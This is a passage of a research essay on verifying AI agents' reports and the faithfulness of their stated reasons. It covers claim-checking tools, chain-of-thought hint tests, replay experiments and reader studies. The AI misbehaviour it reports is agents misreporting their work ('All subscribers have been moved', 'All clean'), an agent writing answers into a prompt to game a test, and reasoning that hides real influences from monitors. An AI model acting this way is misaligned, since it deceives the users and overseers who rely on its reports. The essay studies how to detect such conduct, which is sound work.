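Yang and colleagues suggest questions for each category of false claim, such as whether the evidence belongs to the version the report names. Combined with the matching that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, they lead to a procedure that a person or a program can follow:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false. Words such as "all" and "verified" count as claims.
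2. Decide whether each claim concerns an action, something the agent says it didn't do, or a result.
3. Before opening the log, write down what it would have to contain if the claim were true.
4. Find the entry and read its result as well as the command.
5. Check that the entry concerns the same object, version and quantity as the claim.
6. For a claimed result, find the check behind it and ask what that check would have shown if the work had gone wrong.
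7. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled, and reword it to fit the evidence.
8. Go through the log and the list of decisions for anything the report should have mentioned.

The third step guards against the leniency that undermined the model's verdicts in the narrative study. Someone who reads a confident claim and then looks for support will usually find something that seems related. Writing down beforehand that the log must contain a push makes it harder to accept a status check as evidence.

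Reading a command's result matters because the command can run without establishing what the agent reports. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a program that looks for faults in code and kept only the line of output with the number of files checked, 236, and the number of fixes applied, zero. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

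The fifth step would have caught an agent that reported a new version of a website as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was run on the previous version. The sixth step would have caught an agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

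How much a missing log entry matters depends on whether the log would normally contain one. If the log has no entry for a test run, a claim that the tests passed is unsupported. But some actions have normal side effects that are not logged separately. If an installation command normally creates a file, it would be pedantic to reject a claim that the file exists just because it has no log entry.

Few returning users will go through eight steps for every claim, so software should do most of the checking before the user comes back. A person should start with the claims that the next action depends on. For the newsletter's owner, these are the claims relevant to closing the old account.

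### Tools that check claims

A claim-to-evidence graph makes evidence easier to find by letting a reviewer follow links from a claim back to the original records. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside an agent and builds this graph from the agent's session. The lowest layer holds the original records, which the program copies and indexes by fixed rules. Above it, a language model groups related records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output, and groups those into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. The model also adds labelled links. A "supports" link joins evidence to a claim, "produces" joins an action to a file it created, and "checked_by" joins a piece of work to the test that examined it.

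In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a Python library and ended by reporting one passing test run. From the graph, a reviewer could see that the first tests covered the function's main behaviour, and that the agent had only later added a check for missing inputs and a separate test for it.

A model generates the groups and links, and some may be wrong, so Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records visible. They offer two demonstrations of their own as evidence but don't measure how often the links are right or whether reviewers catch more errors. A correct link can also mislead. In the newsletter run, "verified" would link to a real comparison, and a reader who saw the link but didn't open it might feel reassured.

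Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector goes further by judging the claims. It gives the model GPT-6 Astra the whole report, the record of the work that preceded it, and a checklist based on the four categories of false claim. The model picks out the checkable claims and returns a judgement on each, with the relevant evidence. They tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of their reports and compared it with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

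| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Share of its alarms that were right | 91% | 79% |

These rates imply that about 484 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms. The simple request missed about 195. FaithDetector is a large improvement, and accurate enough to be worth running before a user sees a report.

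How well FaithDetector would do on other data is less certain, because its categories and test reports come from the same collection of coding sessions, although Yang and colleagues kept related sessions apart. They also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Nor does the result show that the checker that failed in the narrative study is reliable. That model judged only the claims that simple rules couldn't classify, and the hand coders in the two studies applied different standards of support.

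FaithDetector checks only the claims a report contains. It could flag "All subscribers have been moved", but it could not flag the omission of a test message, because the report makes no claim about one. A designer also needs a way to find unmentioned choices, which is a harder task and one at which the monitors described earlier did poorly.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, try to detect a false report while the agent is still working, by looking inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. MCAIR takes the hidden state from one layer at the first step of the run, a weighted average from the two or three most recent steps, and the one from the current step. It joins them into a single list z and calculates

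risk = σ(w · z + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on runs that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the system prompts the agent to review what it obtained and disclose any failure or substitute source. The system also runs this check before the agent delivers its report.

The score ranked an unfaithful run above a faithful one 91 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model. A separate language model that read the runs did so 84 percent of the time at best. Adding the prompts cut the share of unfaithful reports from 57 to 16 percent on average across two models and three sets of instructions. (The "40.6%" reduction that Xu and colleagues report is in percentage points.) Instructing the agent to report honestly achieved a good part of this reduction. For Qwen3-8B, that instruction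 alone cut the rate from 74 to 33 percent, and adding MCAIR cut it to 10 percent.

The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service normally don't have. Xu and colleagues tested it only on three fairly small open models. All of their unfaithful examples came from tasks they had made impossible, for instance by supplying a broken file reader, while most of the faithful examples came from tasks that could be done. The score may therefore partly reflect that a task is going badly rather than that the report will be false. The newsletter agent could have moved everyone, so its case is unlike the unfaithful examples MCAIR was trained on. A high score also doesn't identify the false claim, so somebody still has to compare the report with the log.

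### "All", "moved" and "verified"

The newsletter agent's report reads, "All subscribers have been moved and the import was verified." If all of them were moved, the log must show that everyone on the old list arrived at the new provider. Steps 59 and 158 show that only 11,160 of the 13,000 did, so the log contradicts the claim. The agent may not have counted inactive people as subscribers, but the instruction made no exception for them and the report doesn't mention one.

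"Moved" is partly right. The provider accepted the 11,160 rows, and the agent's comparison confirmed that they arrived, but the regions did not move. The agent also copied the rows and deleted nothing, so the old account still has the complete list. An owner who takes "moved" literally may think the old account is empty and safe to close.

A checker that only looked for a verification step would accept "verified", because the log contains 11 comparison steps. The sixth step of the procedure exposes the fault described at the start. The agent compared the import with a file it had already filtered, so the comparison supports the claim that the provider stored what the agent sent, but does not show whether the agent included everyone in what it sent.

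The last step, from the log back to the report, turns up the skipped test and the open account. A faithful report of about the same plainness would be:

> The new provider has 11,160 of your 13,000 subscribers. The agent left out the other 1,840 and dropped the region column. The imported rows match the file the agent uploaded, but that file was already missing those subscribers and the region column. The agent did not send a test message. Your old account is still open and has the full list.

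## Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

The corrected report contains no reasons, and the log is a poor source of them. In its decision record at step 57, the agent wrote that it was leaving out the 1,840 people because mail to dormant addresses might send later issues to spam folders. The log shows that the agent wrote this before it wrote the script that removed them, but not that concern about spam led it to write the script.

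*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its output. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. The newsletter's owner faces a similar problem. They would have investigated at once if the agent had written that it left people out because their names were too long, but a sensible remark about spam folders gives them no reason to.

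### Reasons that only have to sound right

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, aimed for plausible explanations. They had 60 people play the arcade game Frogger and explain each move aloud. They then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these explained moves to produce the kind of sentence a player might give for any move. They acknowledge that such sentences don't necessarily reveal how an agent really decides.

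In the first test, 128 people rated the sentences well above random explanations, including on whether they helped people understand why the agent behaved as it did. But human players made the moves in this test, so the sentences did not explain a program's decisions.

A second test compared explanations from two versions of the network, one that received only the squares near the frog and one that received the whole board. 46 people said they would want the whole-board explanations from a robot that had just made a mistake, and 17 chose the other kind. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a program could play well using only the nearby squares, so the more popular explanations could include things that such a program never used.

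People may explain their own choices in a similar way. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

They also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Most people got stuck until the experimenter casually set one cord swinging. They then typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Everyone who had first received a useless hint credited that one instead.

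Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often judge what would be a likely cause of it, much as an onlooker would, rather than remembering how they decided. In one study, students said that certain passages made a scene from a novel more moving, although removing the passages made no detectable difference. Students who read the scene without the passages predicted that they would have almost exactly the same effect.

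Such explanations can still be right, particularly when the real influence is noticeable and one people expect to matter. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often everyday explanations fail. But the results are a reason to be cautious about an agent's stated reasons. Anyone who has run a mailing list could have guessed the newsletter agent's reason, so sounding right is weak evidence that it drove the choice.

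### Before the act, afterwards, or from another model

The reasons an agent writes before acting can influence what it does, because a language model generates each piece of text from the text before it. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested this on 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong reason for the worse action, the original model took that action in about 82 percent of cases, and a version trained to compare actions took it in 28 percent. When the trained version had to choose without writing any reasons, its accuracy fell only from 86.5 to about 81 percent. Writing reasons therefore made some difference, but the model would usually have made the same choice without them.

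*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found similarly mixed results. Replacing the beginning of an agent's reasoning with one from another decision changed what the agent did, but changes in its individual beliefs did not consistently explain changes in which action it preferred.

*Making Software Meaningful* proposes letting a coding agent commit a change only if the agent has tied it to a hypothesis formed in advance. This prevents the agent from inventing the hypothesis once it knows the result, but the agent could still settle on a choice first and then write a respectable reason for it just before acting.

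If the owner asks for a reason the next morning, the agent composes a new answer. It can use the log and whatever remains of its earlier reasoning, but it is unclear whether it can also use anything an outsider couldn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model can, if asked in the right way, report on internal steps that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. One study covered in that review counts against the hypothesis because models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than that of other models.

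*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that others had taken as signs of introspection. In the first, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well, so the task didn't require introspection. In the second, models had to detect whether someone had altered their internal states. Four models often reported such tampering when the researchers had changed only the prompt. The paper concludes that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, which doesn't mean that models can't introspect. It also cites work in which a specially trained model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did.

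An agent asked the next morning why it made a decision may answer accurately without remembering its reasons. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defines introspection as requiring that the model had registered the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. An agent that instead works out its motive by reading the log is making an inference the owner could also make.

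The reasons an agent gives for decisions it made under pressure deserve extra suspicion. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that as pressure to finish a task builds, agents' explanations shift from applying rules to justifying what they did, but remain just as fluent. Two failed imports in the middle of the night are a mild form of this pressure.

When an agent recorded no reason, another model can try to infer one from its actions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested how well such inferences predict behaviour, using simulated agents whose beliefs and desires the researchers could set. A model saw half of an agent's path, inferred its beliefs and desires, and predicted which goal the agent would pursue if one of those beliefs or desires were different. Its first guess was right in 6 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the setting,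 and the right goal was among its top five guesses in 33 to 47 percent. Several goals often remain possible halfway along a path, so some of these errors were unavoidable. A finished run provides more evidence, but a reason inferred from it is still a guess.

### Changing one input

The standard test of a stated reason is to ask the model a question twice, the second time with one thing changed, such as an added hint that a certain answer is correct. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. The test needs no access to the model's internals.

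Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased prompts systematically changed models' answers even though the models never mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported rates of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without such training. Reasoning models seem to acknowledge what influenced them more often, but the figure for a single model depends heavily on the test.

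Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, they acknowledged 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the hints that influenced their answers. The grading is also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In these tests the hint is in the question, whereas an agent gets most of its information from files and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They asked 15 models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and put evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a tool result. Among the answers that followed the user's leanings, they measured how often the model's reasoning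 recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded it less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed a related gap in only seven models, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

This is worrying for agents' accounts of delegated work, since nearly everything the newsletter agent learned came through tools. But Gema and colleagues studied opinions given after a single scripted tool call. They did not ask an agent to explain a choice it had made hours earlier in a long run, and agents might do better or worse at that.

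*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unmentioned biases even with naturally worded questions, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests with planted hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test demands too much, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that names one real cause of a choice and omits another is incomplete but not false. However, the omitted cause may be the one a returning user would have objected to.

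Users often can't read the reasoning anyway. Anthropic tells developers that the visible "thinking" text from its Claude models is always a summary of the raw reasoning, and that many of the models omit it by default. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* claims that the summary preserves the key ideas, but it could leave out a passing remark that affected the choice because the remark didn't seem important. Final answers contain even less of the reasoning. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the answers. Reasoning may not become easier to check, either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor was.

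### Whether to report reasons at all

One response is to leave out stated reasons and report only what someone can check. The count of 1,840 people, the 12-month rule and the fact that the old account still has their addresses are enough for the owner to decide what to do. The remark about spam folders is unverified, and it may persuade the owner to accept a choice they would otherwise have questioned. It may also seem as well supported as the statements with step numbers beside it.

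An agent's stated reasons are worth keeping even when nobody knows whether they are faithful, because they usually contain claims about the world that people can check. For example, the owner or an expert can settle whether mail to dormant addresses harms delivery, or whether recorded opens show who reads the newsletter, without knowing what drove the agent. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) takes this approach to coding agents, checking individual claims in their reasoning and whether the false ones affected the resulting code.

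A stated reason also commits the agent to an argument the user can contest. Without one, the user can object only to the result. The owner can reply, for example, that the separate label would have served the same aim. They can also check whether the agent applies the same principle to the next list.

The second position is stronger, provided that the account labels the reason as the agent's own and the user doesn't treat it as grounds for accepting the work. A user can ask whether the decision would still be acceptable if the reason were false. If not, somebody should test the reason or reverse the decision. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) similarly combines the two positions. It takes possible claims about a model from detailed explanations, then tests them by running the model on an edited situation.

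### Replaying the choice about the 1,840 addresses

Replay applies the altered-input test to a decision in a finished run. Debrief, a 1994 program that explained a simulated pilot's decisions, did this by removing features of the situation one at a time. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) calls for replay, or an estimate validated against it, to support any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history. The investigator restores the situation at the time of the decision, changes only the relevant part of what the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell what caused the decision from what merely happened alongside it.

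*Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests an agent that searches for documents by deleting one of the ten documents in a set of search results, rerunning the agent from that step, and attributing whatever changes to the missing document. That inference depends on the agent doing the same thing when it is rerun with nothing deleted, which an investigator has to check.

Restoring the situation can also go wrong unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed program in place of an AI model. Restored copies always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved copies lacked the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed, and saving it removed every difference.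 None of the differences changed the final grade, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed them.

Suppose that in the newsletter run, the agent had read two of the new provider's web pages before step 57. A help page warned that mail to dormant addresses harms delivery. A pricing page listed a limit of 12,000 subscribers for the owner's plan, including any stored under a separate label. The decision record doesn't mention the limit, but 11,160 people fit within it and 13,000 don't. The limit would also explain why the agent rejected the separate label, which the stated reason does not.

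To test this, a developer restores the files and the agent's context to their state just before step 57. The developer replaces both mail accounts with copies so that no rerun can affect real subscribers, then has the agent make the decision 20 times in each of three conditions.

| What the agent reads | Reruns that left out the 1,840 | Of those, how many recorded the plan limit as a reason |
|---|---|---|
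| Both pages unchanged | 17 of 20 | 1 of 17 |
| Plan limit raised to 20,000 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Warning about dormant addresses removed | 16 of 20 | 2 of 16 |

If the limit had no influence, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 5 would occur in about one in 3,000 such experiments. The limit therefore almost certainly affected the choice. The agent hardly ever mentioned it in its records, so the stated reason was incomplete at best. Removing the warning made no clear difference, since the gap between 16 and 17 could easily be due to chance.

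The repetition is essential because one rerun in each condition could easily have pointed to the wrong page. If the agent leaves people out 85 percent of the time, two reruns with nothing changed will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15).

The 60 reruns show how the agent tends to choose in this situation, but not what happened that night, when the limit may have played no part. The third row also doesn't rule out the worry about spam as a reason, because the model probably learned during training that dormant addresses harm delivery, and deleting a web page doesn't remove that knowledge. Two reasons may also each be enough to produce the choice, in which case removing only one changes nothing.

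A replay can test only the facts that somebody thinks of changing, and a change may alter more than the investigator intended. For example, if the investigator substitutes a plan with room for 20,000 people, the agent might infer that the owner expects to grow and wants to keep everyone. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* recommends treating a test as inconclusive when an edit changes several meaningful things at once. Some replays are impossible because a website has changed or the model is no longer available. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may also be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers.

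The owner of one newsletter won't pay for 60 reruns, but a company whose agent moves hundreds of mailing lists might, because the result would apply to all of them. The company could then add a line to its explanations saying that the agent gave delivery as its reason, but that the plan's limit had more effect on the decision in tests.

Reruns cannot establish whether leaving the 1,840 people out was right. But an owner who knows about the limit can consider whether reaching those readers is worth the price of a larger plan, a question that the stated reason concealed.

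## Testing an account on people who were absent

An account can mention the plan's limit of 12,000 subscribers and still fail, because the owner may overlook it. The designer can't judge this by rereading the account, since they already know about the limit and the missing people. The account needs to be tested on readers who did not see the run and don't know what went wrong.

### Readers, runs and an answer key

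Existing studies only partly recreate this situation. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 20 people review finished runs, but the participants first watched a replay of each one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer by having participants imagine returning to a finished task.

Readers need to know what the user wanted. Wu and colleagues gave participants a workplace scenario as well as the prompt. The scenario mattered in two of the four main tasks because the mistake was in the prompt itself. In a test of the newsletter account, readers would need to know whether the owner sends regional editions to judge how serious the dropped column is.

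The test also needs runs without flaws. Every run that Wu and colleagues used was flawed, so a participant who rejected every one would have scored perfectly.

Flaws can come from real runs, or the designer can plant them. Real ones are more lifelike but may be so subtle that nobody finds them with any account, and then they can't show which account is better. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked people to find faults in the reasoning of a game-playing agent. In trial sessions people rarely located some of the agent's natural faults, so the researchers exaggerated several of them.

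Before the test starts, someone has to decide which runs are flawed. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, describes a good way to check those decisions. Two people separately reviewed the same records, judged each action by what the agent knew at the time, and answered "Unsure" when the records didn't contain enough to answer a question. They agreed on all 60 answers, though both were researchers on the benchmark and they reviewed only ten cases.

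Readers should have a similar option. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants answer "Insufficient information to confirm" and realised during the study that this was a valid answer for several tasks.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask questions with known answers, such as how many subscribers the agent left out | A reader can answer them all and see nothing wrong |
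| Flaws found | Count the known flaws a reader names, and the share of reported flaws that are real | Flaws missing from the answer key |
| Time | Record how long a reader takes to decide | A quick decision may be wrong |
| Confidence | Average the ratings separately for right and wrong decisions | How often the reader is right |
| Workload | Use a questionnaire on mental demand, effort and frustration | An account may be easy to read because it omits the hard part |
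| Next decision | Ask what the reader would do now, and compare it with a prepared answer | A reader may do the right thing for a wrong reason |

The choice of measure can change which explanation looks best. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues) reviews a series of experiments that began with 124 people watching an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw a map of what the agent was attending to, a chart of the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both were significantly better at describing how the agent worked than those who saw neither. The chart helped people predict the agent's next move more than the map did, but results varied widely from one decision to the next.

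A returning user has to judge finished work and act on it, so the most important measures are which flaws they find and what they decide next. The other measures help explain why an account succeeded or failed.

### AgentGUI's comprehension test

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood an agent's runs. AgentGUI is a program for observing and steering long-running agents, with separate views of an agent's activity, time, files and terminal output. They compared it with an agent's existing dashboard, which arranged the same kinds of information differently. Each of eight participants studied one run in each interface and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time.

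Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93 percent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard. One participant scored only 50 percent with the dashboard, and the other seven averaged about 84. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

Eight people are enough for a simple test of whether chance could explain the difference in time. If the interfaces were equally good, each participant's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign those eight directions, and

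p = (number of assignments with an average difference at least as large as the observed one) / 256

For time, p was 0.023, because six of the 256 possible assignments gave a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the eight participants were similar and may not represent other users.

The larger problem is that the quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, while a returning user has to work out where to look. In one of the runs, an agent assigned to improve a prompt for answering medical questions wrote the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions. It scored 100 percent in practice but 42 percent on the real test. Someone could answer questions about that run's files and timing without noticing that the run was worthless. The study scored such answers and did not score decisions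 to accept or reject a run.

### From understanding a run to judging it

Wu and colleagues measured both. Their participants reviewed runs in a chat interface with a checklist of steps and the finished output. In half the sessions, they also had a graph showing each step and how data passed between steps.

Participants recalled 94 percent of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78 percent without it. They answered 82 percent of questions about the process correctly with the graph and 57 percent without it, and they judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. Even with the graph, they misjudged about a third of the runs, though they rated their understanding at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

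How much the graph helped depended on the flaw. When the prompt had sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, five of six participants with the graph noticed, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent should have added only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet, but it read the existing reviews without using them to filter out duplicates. Two of six participants with the graph noticed, compared with none of five without it. This flaw resembles the one in the newsletter agent's comparison with the filtered file, where the step was present but didn't work as intended.

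Participants who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10. Participants chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect who was more careful.

Participants then did a related task, succeeding in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 without it, but the difference was not significant. This is an imperfect test of how well people make the next decision, because one group edited the graph and the other wrote a prompt. A more direct test would tell readers that the next newsletter goes out in two days and ask what they would do. A reader could notice the 1,840 missing people and still lose the addresses by closing the old account.

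### Preference, trust and empty explanations

Asking readers which account they prefer or how transparent it feels, as in the ratings of Atlas, is much easier, but their answers can conflict even with each other. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants rank four displays, the agent's full original record came last for preference and first for helping them check an answer. In their next study, described earlier, participants' confidence rose even though they caught no more wrong answers.

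An explanation can also raise trust without telling the reader anything. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from a photocopier experiment by Langer and colleagues. When a stranger asked to go first with a small copying job, 60 percent of people agreed if given no reason, 94 percent if the stranger said they were in a rush, and 93 percent if the stranger gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

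Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock diet app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The two groups that saw explanations gave similar trust ratings, mostly higher than those from the group that saw none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four of the ten people in each of those two groups chose it, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

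Groups of ten are too small to be conclusive, and the effect may not be general. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Explanations can therefore raise or lower trust even when the quality of the work stays the same.

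Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. For the newsletter run, an empty account could read:

> The agent prepared your list for the new provider. It dealt with import problems so that the import could finish. It then ran the checks that a move of this kind requires.

A fair control would be an uninformative account with the same length and layout as the real one and access to the same log. If readers of the real account find no more flaws than readers of the control, the real account's content isn't helping them, even if they like it.

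### Giving readers a procedure

A reader with a good account may still not know how to work through it. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), the adaptation of the Army's reviews mentioned at the start, provides a fixed procedure. A facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the person assessing the agent says what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what they would change. At the end, they draw general lessons.

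Dodge and colleagues tried this with 11 students and then with 22. Both groups assessed an agent playing a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Only one of the first 11 called the procedure unhelpful, but neither study included people who worked without it. In the second study, 10 of the 21 participants with usable recordings only moved around the explanation diagram and zoomed. A test should therefore let readers use an account as they normally would, without prompting them to open every layer.

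Khanna and colleagues ran the controlled comparison with 65 people who knew such games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations of the agent's choices, and those explanations contained ten known faults. One fault was that the agent predicted two new units from a building that could produce only one. The researchers decided by coin toss who would use AAR/AI; 33 people did and 32 did not.

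| | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The procedure roughly tripled the share of faults that people found. (Khanna and colleagues also say its users were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.) Its users spent more time but did not report a significantly higher workload. They still missed about three quarters of the faults, even though they had been warned from the start that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, a warning that a returning user does not get.

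The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped, because people using it answered extra questions, could label what they found, and had to finish one part of the explanation before starting another. Asking users what should happen before showing them what did is an easy part to borrow. Dodge and colleagues explain in their review of the series that they wanted people to second-guess the agent instead of going along with it, though they did not test this part separately. If the newsletter's owner had first written "all 13,000 people are with the new provider", the figure 11,160 would have contradicted what they wrote.

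### Accepting sound runs and rejecting flawed ones

A test has to show whether an account leads to appropriate reliance, which means accepting an agent's sound work and rejecting its flawed work. Suppose users judge 40 runs, 30 sound and 10 flawed, with each of two accounts. Rejecting a sound run counts as a loss of one unit, perhaps an hour of needless checking, and accepting a flawed run counts as a loss of ten.

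| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound runs accepted | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Flawed runs accepted | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 27 + 4 = 31 (77.5%) | 24 + 8 = 32 (80%) |
| Cost of mistakes | 3 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 63 | 6 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 26 |

Users are almost equally accurate with either account, but their mistakes with account A carry more than twice the total penalty. A user who accepted every run unread would be right 75 percent of the time, with a penalty of 100. Rejecting every run would bring a penalty of only 30, which is lower than the penalty with account A.

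Test sets usually contain a higher proportion of flawed runs than real use does, and this difference can change which account makes users right more often. If only 10 of 100 runs were flawed and users accepted the same proportions of sound and flawed runs, they would be right 85 times with account A and 80 times with account B. Account A would still cost more, at 69 against 38. Account B costs less as long as more than one run in 41 is flawed. A study should therefore report results for sound and flawed runs separately, so that others can apply their own costs and proportions.

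### A test protocol and its sample sizes

A designer could compare two accounts in this way:

1. Collect 24 runs of the kind users will delegate, half sound and half flawed, and include flaws of omission such as a skipped test. Have two people label them independently.
2. Prepare both accounts and an empty one for every run, with the full log available beneath each.
3. Recruit people who delegate such work and assign each of them at random to one type of account.
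4. Give each reader eight runs, four of them flawed, without revealing how many. Include the instruction and the user's circumstances.
5. Ask whether they would accept the work, reject it or can't tell, how confident they are, what is wrong, and what they would do next. Record the time.
6. Ask comprehension questions only after that decision, because a question about missing subscribers would give the flaw away. Leave workload and preference until the end.

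The main result should be the share of flawed runs that readers reject for the right reason. The number of independent judgments needed for each account is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares with the two accounts. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Four judgments by one reader provide less information than four by different readers, because some people are more careful than others. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between one reader's judgments, a test with four judgments per reader needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many judgments as a test with one per reader.

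| Difference to detect | Independent judgments per account | Readers per account |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed runs rejected: 40% against 80%, as in the example | 20 | 8 |
| Flawed runs rejected: 30% against 65%, about what Wu and colleagues found | 29 | 12 |
| Flawed runs rejected: 50% against 70% | 91 | 37 |
| Sound runs accepted: 80% against 90%, as in the example | 197 | 79 |

A test that can detect a 20-point improvement in rejecting flawed runs therefore needs 74 readers for two accounts, or 111 with the empty control. The studies of AgentGUI, the displays by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and Atlas had 8, 12 and 14 participants, respectively. Each participant used both interfaces. This design needs fewer people because it cancels some of the differences between them, but participants may learn from the first interface what to look for in the second.

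With 12 readers per account, the protocol would reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. A designer who can recruit only a dozen people could instead show the account to a few of them at a time and rewrite it whenever several accept the same flawed run.
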